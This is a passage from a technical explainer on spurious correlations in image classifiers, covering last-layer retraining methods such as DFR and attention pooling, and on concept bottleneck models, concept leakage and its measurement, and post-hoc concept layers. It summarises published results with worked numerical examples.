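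Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way. Its average test accuracy, weighted by how common each group is in training, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. It labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but the way it fitted these exceptions didn't carry over to new ones.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether such a network has learned to recognise the birds. (Their description of the dataset assigns the four group sizes to the wrong groups; the table above has the correct sizes.) They trained several ResNet-50s from ImageNet weights and tested each on the normal test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

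| Training images | Normal backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% with matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% with matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, yet it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the others did. It did so with its original head, so the features contained information about the bird and the head used it, though the background had more influence on the output.

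The last row shows that low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut. The network trained on grey images could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, but it did about as badly on normal backgrounds as the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds can evidently reduce a classifier's accuracy too.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a full image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. A small example shows how this leads to errors. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, while unit 2 is 1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. Suppose also that the "waterbird" logit minus the "landbird" logit gives unit 1 a weight of 1 and unit 2 a weight of 2.

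| Picture | Features | Lead of "waterbird" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 3 | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −1 | landbird (wrong) |
| Waterbird on grey | (1, 0) | 1 | waterbird |

Changing the weights to (1, 0) corrects the mistake without any change to the features.

Networks do not always prefer backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task by training a network to name the background, which made the bird the misleading cue. With a 95% correlation between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete pictures and 93.1% on pictures without birds.

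### When the misleading cue is perfect

The ImageNet weights may already have provided good features for birds. To see what happens without them, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ResNets from random weights on Dominoes, a family of datasets in which each image is one picture stacked on top of another. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the dataset, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top half matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

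With a 100% match, worst-group accuracy was 0% because the networks relied entirely on the top digit. Blanking out the top half doesn't show whether they had learned anything about the bottom half, because an empty area has few white pixels and may look like a 1. So Kirichenko and colleagues trained a linear probe on the frozen features, using images in which the two halves were unrelated.

With a match of 95% or 99%, the probes could identify the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone. With a 100% match, they still did well for digits and clothes but failed for cars and trucks.

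A control makes the results for the 100% match less impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, so it could not have learned about the bottom half, and then fitted a new head to its features. The accuracy was 92.5% for 7 against 9, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles, where guessing gives 50%. The network trained on complete images did clearly better for 7 against 9, at 99%. For clothes it did about as well as the control, so its accuracy doesn't show that it learned anything about clothes in training. General-purpose edge and shape detectors, learned from the digits, may have been enough.

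The network did no better than the control on vehicles either. The easy digit already predicted every training label, and the extractor learned little or nothing useful about the harder picture. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen found that training sometimes made a harder property less decodable, even though that property predicted the label perfectly. Retraining a linear head cannot recover a property that the features lack.

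### Retraining only the head

If the features are good and the weights are bad, it should be enough to replace the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network in the usual way, misleading cue included.
2. Freeze g and discard h.
3. From images held out of training, take the whole of the smallest group and an equal number of random images from each other group. On Waterbirds this gives about 500 images.
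4. Compute their feature vectors, and rescale each unit to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
5. Fit a new linear head. With y = 1 for waterbirds and y = −1 for landbirds, it minimises

   average of ln(1 + exp(−y(w · z + b))) + λ Σ |w_i|.

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times with different random images, and average the weights.

In the balanced set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so the background doesn't help predict the label, and a weight on unit 2 in the example would only add errors. The |w| penalty sets many weights to zero, as in Wong and colleagues' sparse heads. The penalty matters here because there are 2,048 units and only about 500 images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%.

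DFR was tested on two image datasets and two text datasets. One of the image datasets, CelebA, consists of celebrity photographs. The network has to recognise blond hair, and few of the photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the network has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and in CivilComments, whether a comment is toxic.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
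|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average falls because it gives the most weight to the common groups, where the spurious feature helps. On Waterbirds, DFR did slightly better than the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which trains the whole network to reduce error on its worst group and scored 91.4%. That method needs background labels for every training image, while DFR needs them only for the held-out images.

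DFR also worked when the extractor's training set had no exceptions. On Waterbirds, fitting a new head to balanced data raised the network's worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude from such results that the problem lies in the weights given to the features rather than the features themselves, although they accept that better training could improve the features.

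The conclusion fits Waterbirds well, but much of the performance there comes from ImageNet pretraining. A new head on features from an extractor trained on ImageNet, but never on Waterbirds, reached 88.7%, so training the extractor on Waterbirds added only about four points. On CelebA, the same method reached 73.1%, well below DFR's 88.3%, so there the extractor did learn useful features from data with a strong spurious correlation.

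The method also worked on a cue that nobody had added deliberately, the background in ordinary photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a head for nine broad classes. The model correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds and 86% of objects on randomly swapped backgrounds. Refitting the head on images with swapped backgrounds improved both results.

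### How much comes from the balanced data

DFR both retrains the head and gives it balanced data. To separate these two changes, Hill and colleagues varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, independently in the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the number of images at each stage fixed. To make the comparison fair, they added the held-out images to the training set of the networks whose heads they didn't retrain.

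Retraining the head brought clear gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. When the held-out set was less balanced, worst-group accuracy tended to fall. A retrained head also scored much like a whole network trained at the same group ratio, and the correlation between the two scores was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern.

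Earlier work had reported gains from retraining on held-out data even without group labels. Hill and colleagues found no support for their first explanation, neural collapse, and attribute the gains mainly to implicit balancing of the groups. For example, automatic feature reweighting retrains with each held-out image weighted in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 gets about 30 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. A waterbird on land is likely to have a low p, so the method gives rare groups more influence without using group labels.

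Kirichenko and colleagues are still right that a linear head can't succeed on features that don't encode the bird, however well balanced its data. But a new head fitted to unbalanced images learns much the same bad weights, so nothing went wrong in fitting the original one. Its weights suit a dataset in which water does predict waterbirds. Hill and colleagues add that there is still no substantial theory of why networks learn core features when spurious ones would do.

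### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions. In their training set, 46% of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin near the lesion, and none of the malignant cases do. A network could therefore learn that a patch means "benign". They created the missing group by pasting patches onto some malignant images in the held-out and test sets.

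| Group | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose, but the first and third rows, which cover images without patches, suggest that much of the change was unrelated to patches. With the two classes weighted equally, accuracy on these images rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%, because the new head found more cancers mainly by classifying more lesions as malignant. Malignant cases made up 12% of the training set but half of the balanced set, and this alone would make a head more likely to predict "malignant".

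The results for malignant lesions with patches are also odd. If the original network had used these patches as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse when they were present, but its accuracy was about the same (65.0% against 64.4%). After DFR, a patch made a malignant lesion easier to classify. This may be because every patch on a malignant image was pasted in, while the patches on benign images were real, and the retrained head could use that difference as a new shortcut. Pasting patches onto benign images as well would test this.

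Le and colleagues then used activation maps to see which part of the photograph each unit responded to. Some units responded mainly to patches, edges or bare skin, and DFR had set the weights of the examples they show to zero. It set 96% of all the weights to zero on this dataset and 65% on Waterbirds. Other units responded to the lesion whether or not there was a patch. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one, and DFR kept some of these.

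A linear head can undo simple mixing by subtracting one unit from another, as in the earlier example with stripes and brightness, but switching is harder to undo. Suppose a unit's value is 3 for malignant lesions and 0 for benign ones when the image has no patch, but 5 for both when it has one. In images with a patch, the unit contains no information about the lesion, so the head has to get that information from other units.

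How much harm such units do depends on what the other 2,000 or so contain and how large their weights are. Le and colleagues show a few examples but don't measure this. They also warn that the maps may be inaccurate, which is a reasonable worry because a cell's receptive field extends far beyond its place on the map. A more direct check would be to replace the patch with skin and measure how much each unit's term in the logit changes.

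### Cues that pooling mixes together

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured directly how much each part of a picture affects the output. They worked with Dominoes images that have a digit in one half and a photograph in the other. First they swapped the photograph for one from another image and added up the absolute changes in the network's outputs, giving E_core. Then they restored the photograph and swapped the digit, giving E_spurious. Their score is the average over images of

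E_core / (E_core + E_spurious).

A network trained on images where the digits were unrelated to the labels reached 95.6% accuracy. When the digits were spuriously correlated with the labels in the training data, accuracy was 69.9%, and DFR raised it to 81.6%. Even after DFR, the digit accounted for nearly a fifth of the measured effect, which accuracy alone wouldn't have shown.

Chew and Wang trace the problem largely to average pooling. In the last convolutional layer, a typical channel responded to both halves of the image, with a score near 50%. But the score at a single position in the channel was often close to 0% or 100%, so the two halves were still separate on the grid until pooling merged them.

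Suppose a channel has two cells. One image gives (4, 0) because the channel responds to the digit at the top, and another gives (0, 4) because the channel responds to the truck at the bottom. Both average 2, so the head cannot distinguish the two images using this channel alone.

Their method replaces the average with a weighted sum,

z_i = Σ_p α_i(p) a_i(p),

where a_i(p) is the value of channel i at position p. Average pooling on a 7 × 7 grid uses α_i(p) = 1/49 everywhere. In the new method, a small attention module computes the weights from the contents of the grid, so they can follow an object wherever it appears. In the example, weights of (0, 1) would give 0 for the first image and 4 for the second. Chew and Wang freeze the convolutional layers and train only the attention module and a new head on balanced data.

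This raised the score on Dominoes to 95.2%, almost the same as for the network trained without the correlation. When they trained the module to name the digit instead, the score was 6.1%, which confirms that the grid contained both halves in separable form. Retraining the last convolutional layer along with the head involves more weights but scored only 85.7%, so the gain was not simply due to having more weights to train.

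Attention beat DFR on all six image collections, by 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points on images that break the correlation. The gain on Waterbirds was small, from 73.3% to 74.6%, so pooling was not the main obstacle there. These networks started from random weights, which helps explain why they did worse than those of Kirichenko and colleagues. Attention did not clearly help when the cue was the colour of a digit, because colour and shape then occupy the same positions.

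Whether the extractor g or the head h is at fault on Dominoes depends on where the researcher splits the network. Pooling mixes the two cues, so the fault is in g if the split comes after pooling and in h if it comes before.

### Looking for the core feature in earlier layers

A useful property might also disappear before the last convolutional layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tried to recover such properties by giving the new head access to every layer. They joined the features from all layers of a ResNet-50 into one vector and fitted a linear classifier to balanced data, with a penalty that favours using few features. They then kept the features with the largest weights and trained a final head on those.

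| Dataset | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

Support for the idea is mixed. Only the gain on CelebA is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On HAM10000, the standard deviations over five runs were 2.6 and 1.8 points, about as large as the gain. On Waterbirds, the extra features made results worse. Most of the selected features still came from late layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features using unbalanced data, more came from early layers, which they attribute to strong spurious features there.

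Even the gain on CelebA doesn't prove that the last layer had lost information about hair, because an earlier layer may contain the same information in a form that a linear head can use more easily.

In a sound recording, the misleading cue is mixed with the event from the start. A dog's bark overlaps with the traffic behind it, whereas a bird and the forest around it occupy separate parts of a photograph. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed recordings of events such as coughing with unrelated background sounds that were 8 decibels quieter. They gave classifiers a few labelled clips of each new class and tested them on further clips. The backgrounds in one test matched those in the labelled clips, while in the other they were rearranged so that a clip's background could match that of a different class.

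Nearly all the classifiers did worse with rearranged backgrounds. In two small convolutional networks, this drop in accuracy already appeared when the classifier used features from the first block. However, the choice of classifier head mattered more than the extractor. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for four large pretrained extractors with five labelled clips per class. The prototype head picks the class with the nearest average, the cosine head compares only the directions of feature vectors, and label propagation spreads labels between similar clips.

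| Extractor | Prototypes | Cosine | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 8.3 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| AudioMAE | 13.0 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| AST | 8.5 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 9.7 | 10.4 | 1.5 |

So the features still held most of the information needed to recognise the event, even though the background had affected them from the first layer on. But the comparison favours label propagation, because it uses all the unlabelled test clips together, while the other two heads classify each clip separately.

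Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain the differences by saying that background sounds mainly change the length of the feature vector, not its direction. Their results for the cosine head count against this as a full explanation, because that head ignores length, yet its drop was about as large as the prototype head's.

### Texture and shape

Stripes help to identify a zebra, so texture is not strictly a spurious feature. But a network that relies on texture can misclassify an image when its texture and shape indicate different classes. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually chose the class that matched the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually chose the one that matched the texture.

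Other researchers had found that shape can be partly decoded from the features of such networks. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore tested whether a new head could use this shape information. They trained the head on Stylized ImageNet, in which a computer has repainted each photograph in the style of a painting, so that texture no longer indicates the class. They compared the resulting network with one trained entirely on those images.

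| ResNet-50 | Conflicting pictures labelled by shape | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Same extractor, head retrained on stylised images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained on stylised images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

The original head gave shape less weight than the features allowed. But the new head closed only about a fifth of the gap between the two whole networks, so most of the difference depends on the extractor. The ImageNet features may contain information about shape that is too weak, or too mixed with texture, for a linear head to rely on consistently. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining the whole network to make it rely on shape as much as possible.

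### Telling a faulty head from a faulty extractor

The basic test is to freeze g and fit a new linear head to held-out images in which the core and spurious features vary independently.

First, the researcher should balance the spurious feature within each class but keep the class proportions unchanged. Otherwise a general shift in predictions towards the rarer class, as with the skin lesions, can be mistaken for less reliance on the spurious feature. If the images have been edited, every group needs the same kind of editing.

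Second, the new head's accuracy needs two baselines. The accuracy of a whole network trained on balanced data shows what is possible. The accuracy of a new head on an extractor that could not learn the core feature from the dataset, like the one trained only on the top digits in Dominoes, shows how much a new head can achieve with general-purpose features.

Third, the researcher should swap the spurious feature in the test images and measure how much the logits change, because a classifier head can reach good accuracy in every group and still respond to that feature.

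| Result | Most likely location of the fault |
|---|---|
| A new linear head matches the balanced network, and swapping the cue barely moves the logits | The weights of the old head |
| A linear head fails, but one with a hidden layer succeeds | The extractor, which stores the core feature in a form that a linear head can't read |
| Both heads fail on the pooled features but succeed at an earlier cut | The steps between the two cuts |
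| Both heads fail at every cut, but the balanced network succeeds | The extractor, which never learned the core feature well enough |

The last conclusion requires enough held-out data. If the balanced network fails too, the task may be too hard or the labels may be wrong. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels.

Poor accuracy on the worst group can come from a network's head or from its features, as two ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds show. The one that started from ImageNet weights had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, which a new head raised to 92.9%. That is about the level of a network trained on balanced backgrounds, so the problem was in the old head. The one that started from random weights had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, which a new head raised only to 53.9%, because 4,795 training images had not been enough to learn good features for birds. On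 CelebA, which has 162,770 training images, a network that started from random weights reached 85.0% with a new head, close to the 88.3% of the one that started from ImageNet weights.

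## Models that decide through named concepts

Retraining the head changes how much weight a network gives to the background, but the units it weighs still have no names. The designers of a *concept bottleneck model* choose a set of named concepts before training. The network first predicts a score for each concept, such as "yellow belly" or "hooked beak", and a head then predicts the class from those scores alone. If this works, the class prediction depends only on the named concepts.

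### Training the two parts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an ordinary network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and train it to match concept labels that people have supplied. The extractor then outputs a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x), and the prediction is h(ĉ). With c for the true concepts and y for the true class, there are three ways to train the model:

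- In *independent* training, g learns to predict c from images and h learns to predict y from the true c. The two parts meet only after training.
- In *sequential* training, g learns first in the same way, and h then learns to predict y from the scores that g produces.
- In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error.

Koh and colleagues graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs. They also used 112 yes-or-no concepts to classify the birds in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The table shows the results for birds. The ordinary network has no concept scores, so its concept error comes from linear probes.

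| Training | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the x-rays, all three kinds of bottleneck model did about as well as an ordinary network.

The concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network had an error of 62.7% on the test images, and the joint model had 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears against many backgrounds during training.

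### Correcting a concept

A doctor who disagrees with a concept score can replace it and run the head again. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

Correcting concepts is less straightforward in the bird models, because the sequential and joint heads take concept logits, which have no exact value for "yes". Koh and colleagues set each corrected logit to its 95th percentile over the training images if the concept was present, and to its 5th percentile if absent.

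Corrections worked best in independent models, whose heads had learned from true concept values. The other models' heads had learned from the scores that g produces. In a joint model that graded knee x-rays and had a very small λ, replacing the scores with the true values slightly increased the grading error.

### One score, two species

Suppose that species A and B both have yellow bellies, and that g gives "yellow belly" a score of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. Both scores are above 0.5 and count as "yes", so the concept accuracy is 100%. But the head can compute

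s_B − s_A = 10(ĉ − 0.75),

which is −1.5 for A and 1.5 for B. It separates the species perfectly, although the true concept has the same value for both and couldn't separate them at all. This is *leakage*: a concept score carries information beyond its concept, and the head exploits it.

The explanation "species B, because its belly is yellow" would be false. Correcting a concept score can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a bird of species A has its belly in shadow and its yellow-belly score is only 0.3, the head computes −4.5 and correctly answers A. Someone who notices the yellow belly and raises the score to 0.9 changes the answer to B.

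*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported early evidence of leakage in models with a single concept in the bottleneck. Independent and sequential models predicted the class about as well as a head that received the concept's true value, but the joint model had learned additional information about the class.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare how much a score and the true concept reveal about the class:

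CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, I is mutual information and H is uncertainty. If species A and B are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept gives 0 bits of information about the species and the score gives 1, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. A second measure, interconcept leakage, tests whether two scores predict each other better than the two true concepts do.

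Parisini and colleagues checked these measures against the harm that corrections cause. They gave a model's head the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a head trained on true concepts. Two of their models, trained on pictures of simple shapes, had 100% concept and class accuracy. The head of the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as the comparison head, but the head of the model with λ = 0.01 did 67 percentage points worse. Both leakage measures were higher for the model with λ = 0.01.

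CTL's correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight test settings, and in each it was higher than that of an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. CTL was also close to zero, as it should be, for independently trained models that round their scores to 0 or 1, but the older measure was not.

Leakage generally increased when λ was low, when concepts were missing, and when a linear head was too simple for the true rule. The last cause is awkward, because a simple head is much of the appeal of these models. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear head can compute this from the true values, but one can succeed if the scores leak:

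| True concepts | Class | Scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | yes | (1, 0.4) | 1.4 |
| (0, 1) | yes | (0.4, 1) | 1.4 |
| (1, 1) | no | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and a head that outputs "yes" above 1.3 is always right. But if someone replaces the scores with the true values, the head gets three of the four cases wrong.

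Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask instead what the scores add once all the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores. In simulated data with 30 levels of leakage, the estimate generally fell as leakage decreased, though noise made a few estimates negative.

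The two measures can disagree completely. In the four-row example, CTL is 1 for each concept, because either score alone determines the answer and neither true concept alone gives any information about it. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues is 0, because the two true concepts together already determine the answer. It would also miss leakage on CUB as Koh and colleagues prepared it, because they gave all birds of a species the same concept values, and these values identify the species.

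A low leakage score doesn't show that the head uses the concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both of Parisini and colleagues' measures for four kinds of model. One kind scored almost zero on both because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

### Nothing limits what a score contains

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective, which rewards a score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, one score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

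Their *minimal* concept bottleneck model adds a penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, training minimises

class error + β · concept error + γ Σ_j (ĉ_j − t_j)²,

where ĉ_j is now a logit and its target t_j is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes small differences unreliable. Species A and B would have the same target for "yellow belly", so keeping their scores apart would be costly.

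To measure the effect, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties out of the concept list and estimated how much of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with the minimal version at its strongest penalty. MPI3D contains controlled images of objects, and the task is to name the object's shape.

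| Collection | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, minimal | Class accuracy, ordinary | Class accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy evidently came from information outside the listed concepts. The remedy worked much less well on photographs, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all extra information from varied images is still difficult. Concept accuracy on CUB hardly changed (96.3% against 95.8%). With weaker penalties, correcting concepts worked better than in the ordinary models, where correcting many of them sometimes increased the error.

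They also object to setting corrected logits at the 5th and 95th percentiles, because this ignores how the scores are distributed. If only 3% of training images show a concept, for example, the 95th percentile may be a typical score for an image without it.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also penalises extra information and reports less leakage with no loss of accuracy, even after removing many concepts. Its evidence on leakage is weaker than it looks, because Parisini and colleagues found both of its measures, the Oracle Impurity Score and a related score, unreliable.

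### Yellow bellies recognised from the head

A score can contain exactly the information in its label and still depend on the wrong part of the picture. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, show that the usual CUB labels encourage this. Koh and colleagues set each species' concepts by majority vote, so "yellow belly" can be marked as present in a photograph where the belly is hidden. These labels agree with the original annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A model can reach 100% concept accuracy by identifying the species and outputting that species' list of concepts, without detecting a belly.

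Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original annotations alone. The best one identified 37.5% of birds, compared with 72.6% for a joint bottleneck model. A model that relies only on the named concepts could score higher than 37.5%, since a single person annotated each photograph and yes-or-no labels leave out shades of colour. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

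Much of the accuracy in predicting species came from the size of the image area that each concept score could depend on. Saralajew and colleagues trained networks on the concepts alone, froze the scores and fitted a linear classifier to predict the species. Accuracy was 72% with a ResNet-50, where each score can depend on the whole image, 43% with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 × 9. Smaller patches also lowered concept accuracy, from 95.8% to 90.4% and 76.2%, because some shapes and patterns don't fit inside them.

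Limiting the area didn't ensure that the scores depended on the right part of the bird. In the 33-pixel model, the strongest response was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Many of the body scores depended on the head, which is a good clue to the species. Training on annotations of individual photographs gave more balanced results, 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

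They also tested a *concept embedding model*, which gives the head a vector for each concept instead of a single score. Blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so most of the blurring's effect did not show up in the scores.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Most lists of concepts are incomplete. A list without "scales" can't reliably separate reptiles from other animals, however well a model predicts the concepts on it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a model with an incomplete list must either be inaccurate or use information that isn't on the list, which is called leakage. Banning leakage makes the classifier less accurate and leaves the explanation just as incomplete.

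He calls leakage *benign* if the representation retains what the image reveals about the class beyond the listed concepts, and if it stores the information about each concept in a known part, so that a correction can change that part without disturbing the rest. For species A and B, the model could set "yellow belly" to 1 for both and store the difference between them in a separate, unnamed unit.

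To encourage this, he adds the class error that remains after every concept has been set to its true value. A model can reduce this error only by making good use of corrections. He tested it on CUB with just 22 concepts, in a model that also had 500 unnamed units:

| | Independent model, no unnamed units | Model with 500 unnamed units |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.939 | 0.937 |

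Corrections improved the second model's accuracy too. On average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting weights shared 4.5 of the five. Without the added error term, the overlap was 2.0.

These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are less convincing as a defence of the explanations. The five largest weights can match while hundreds of smaller ones determine the output in many cases, as Wong and colleagues found in dense heads. The extra 26 points of accuracy also depend on unnamed information. That may be acceptable to a birdwatcher who wants to correct the beak colour, but an auditor who needs to rule out reliance on the background can't accept it, because information about the background could enter through the unnamed units.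 Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

### Random concepts in a finished network

Few image collections have concept labels, so a *post-hoc* concept bottleneck model adds a small concept layer and a new head to the frozen g of an ordinary trained network. The prediction is h(Pz), where P contains the concept layer's weights. These weights can come from concept activation vectors trained on another collection, such as Broden, or a vision-language model such as CLIP can label the concepts in the images to be classified.

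In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) filled P with random numbers, so that its "concepts" meant nothing, and trained only a linear head on top. On CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Elements (a collection of synthetic shapes), accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a concept layer. Layers with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random layers of the same size.

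Their proof explains how this is possible. It makes three assumptions:

1. The feature vectors lie in a flat space of m dimensions, so z = Ut, where the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length 1 and t lists the amount of each.
2. The original head is linear, with logits Wz.
3. The concept layer computes ĉ = σ(Pz), where P has K random rows, K is at least m, and σ is a function that can be undone.

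Undoing σ gives σ⁻¹(ĉ) = Pz = (PU)t. The matrix PU has K rows and m columns. Because P is random, these columns are independent with probability 1, so the equations have a single solution for t:

t = (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(ĉ), with (PU)⁺ = ((PU)ᵀPU)⁻¹(PU)ᵀ.

Multiplying t by U recovers z, and multiplying by W gives the original logits:

Wz = WU(PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(ĉ).

For example, suppose a network has two features, z₁ and z₂, and its logit is z₁ − z₂. Let two arbitrary concepts be 2z₁ − z₂ and z₁ + z₂. A new head that weights them by 2/3 and −1/3 gives the original logit for every z. If z = (3, 2), the concepts equal 4 and 5, and the new head gives (8 − 5)/3 = 1, the same as the original logit. This is the same rewriting of features described earlier. If 2,048 units varied in only 100 directions, 100 random concepts would be enough to reproduce the logits.

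Real feature vectors may lie on a curved set rather than in a flat space. Random projections approximately preserve distances on such sets, by a related theorem, and the number needed grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with the number of units. The head may then have to be nonlinear to recover the features. The proof shows that a suitable head exists, but not that training will find it. The experiments provide some evidence on this point, since the features became easier to reconstruct from the random concepts as more concepts were used.

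### How real concepts go wrong

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two reasons why a concept layer can be wrong even when its designers chose sensible concepts. The first is a difference between the images that teach the concept and those the network has to classify. Stripes in abstract patterns may produce different features from stripes on an animal. The concept error on the new images is at most

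error on the teaching images + d/2 + two further terms,

where d measures how different the two sets of features are. The further terms cover limited data and any change in what the concept means. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and compute 2(1 − 2ε) from its error rate ε. If it can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. This estimate needs no concept labels for the new images. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 between Broden and CUB.

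The second reason is systematic labelling errors. Let δ_k be the error in the label for concept k. Training on the wrong labels still produces the right concept layer if the average of δ_k z_j is zero for every unit j, because the errors cancel. They don't cancel if the labeller reports a boat whenever it detects water, because the errors are correlated with the features for water.

Elements has known concepts, so Schmalwasser and colleagues could replace the trained head with an ideal one that maps concepts to classes by the correct rule.

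| How the concept layer learned | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, ideal head |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

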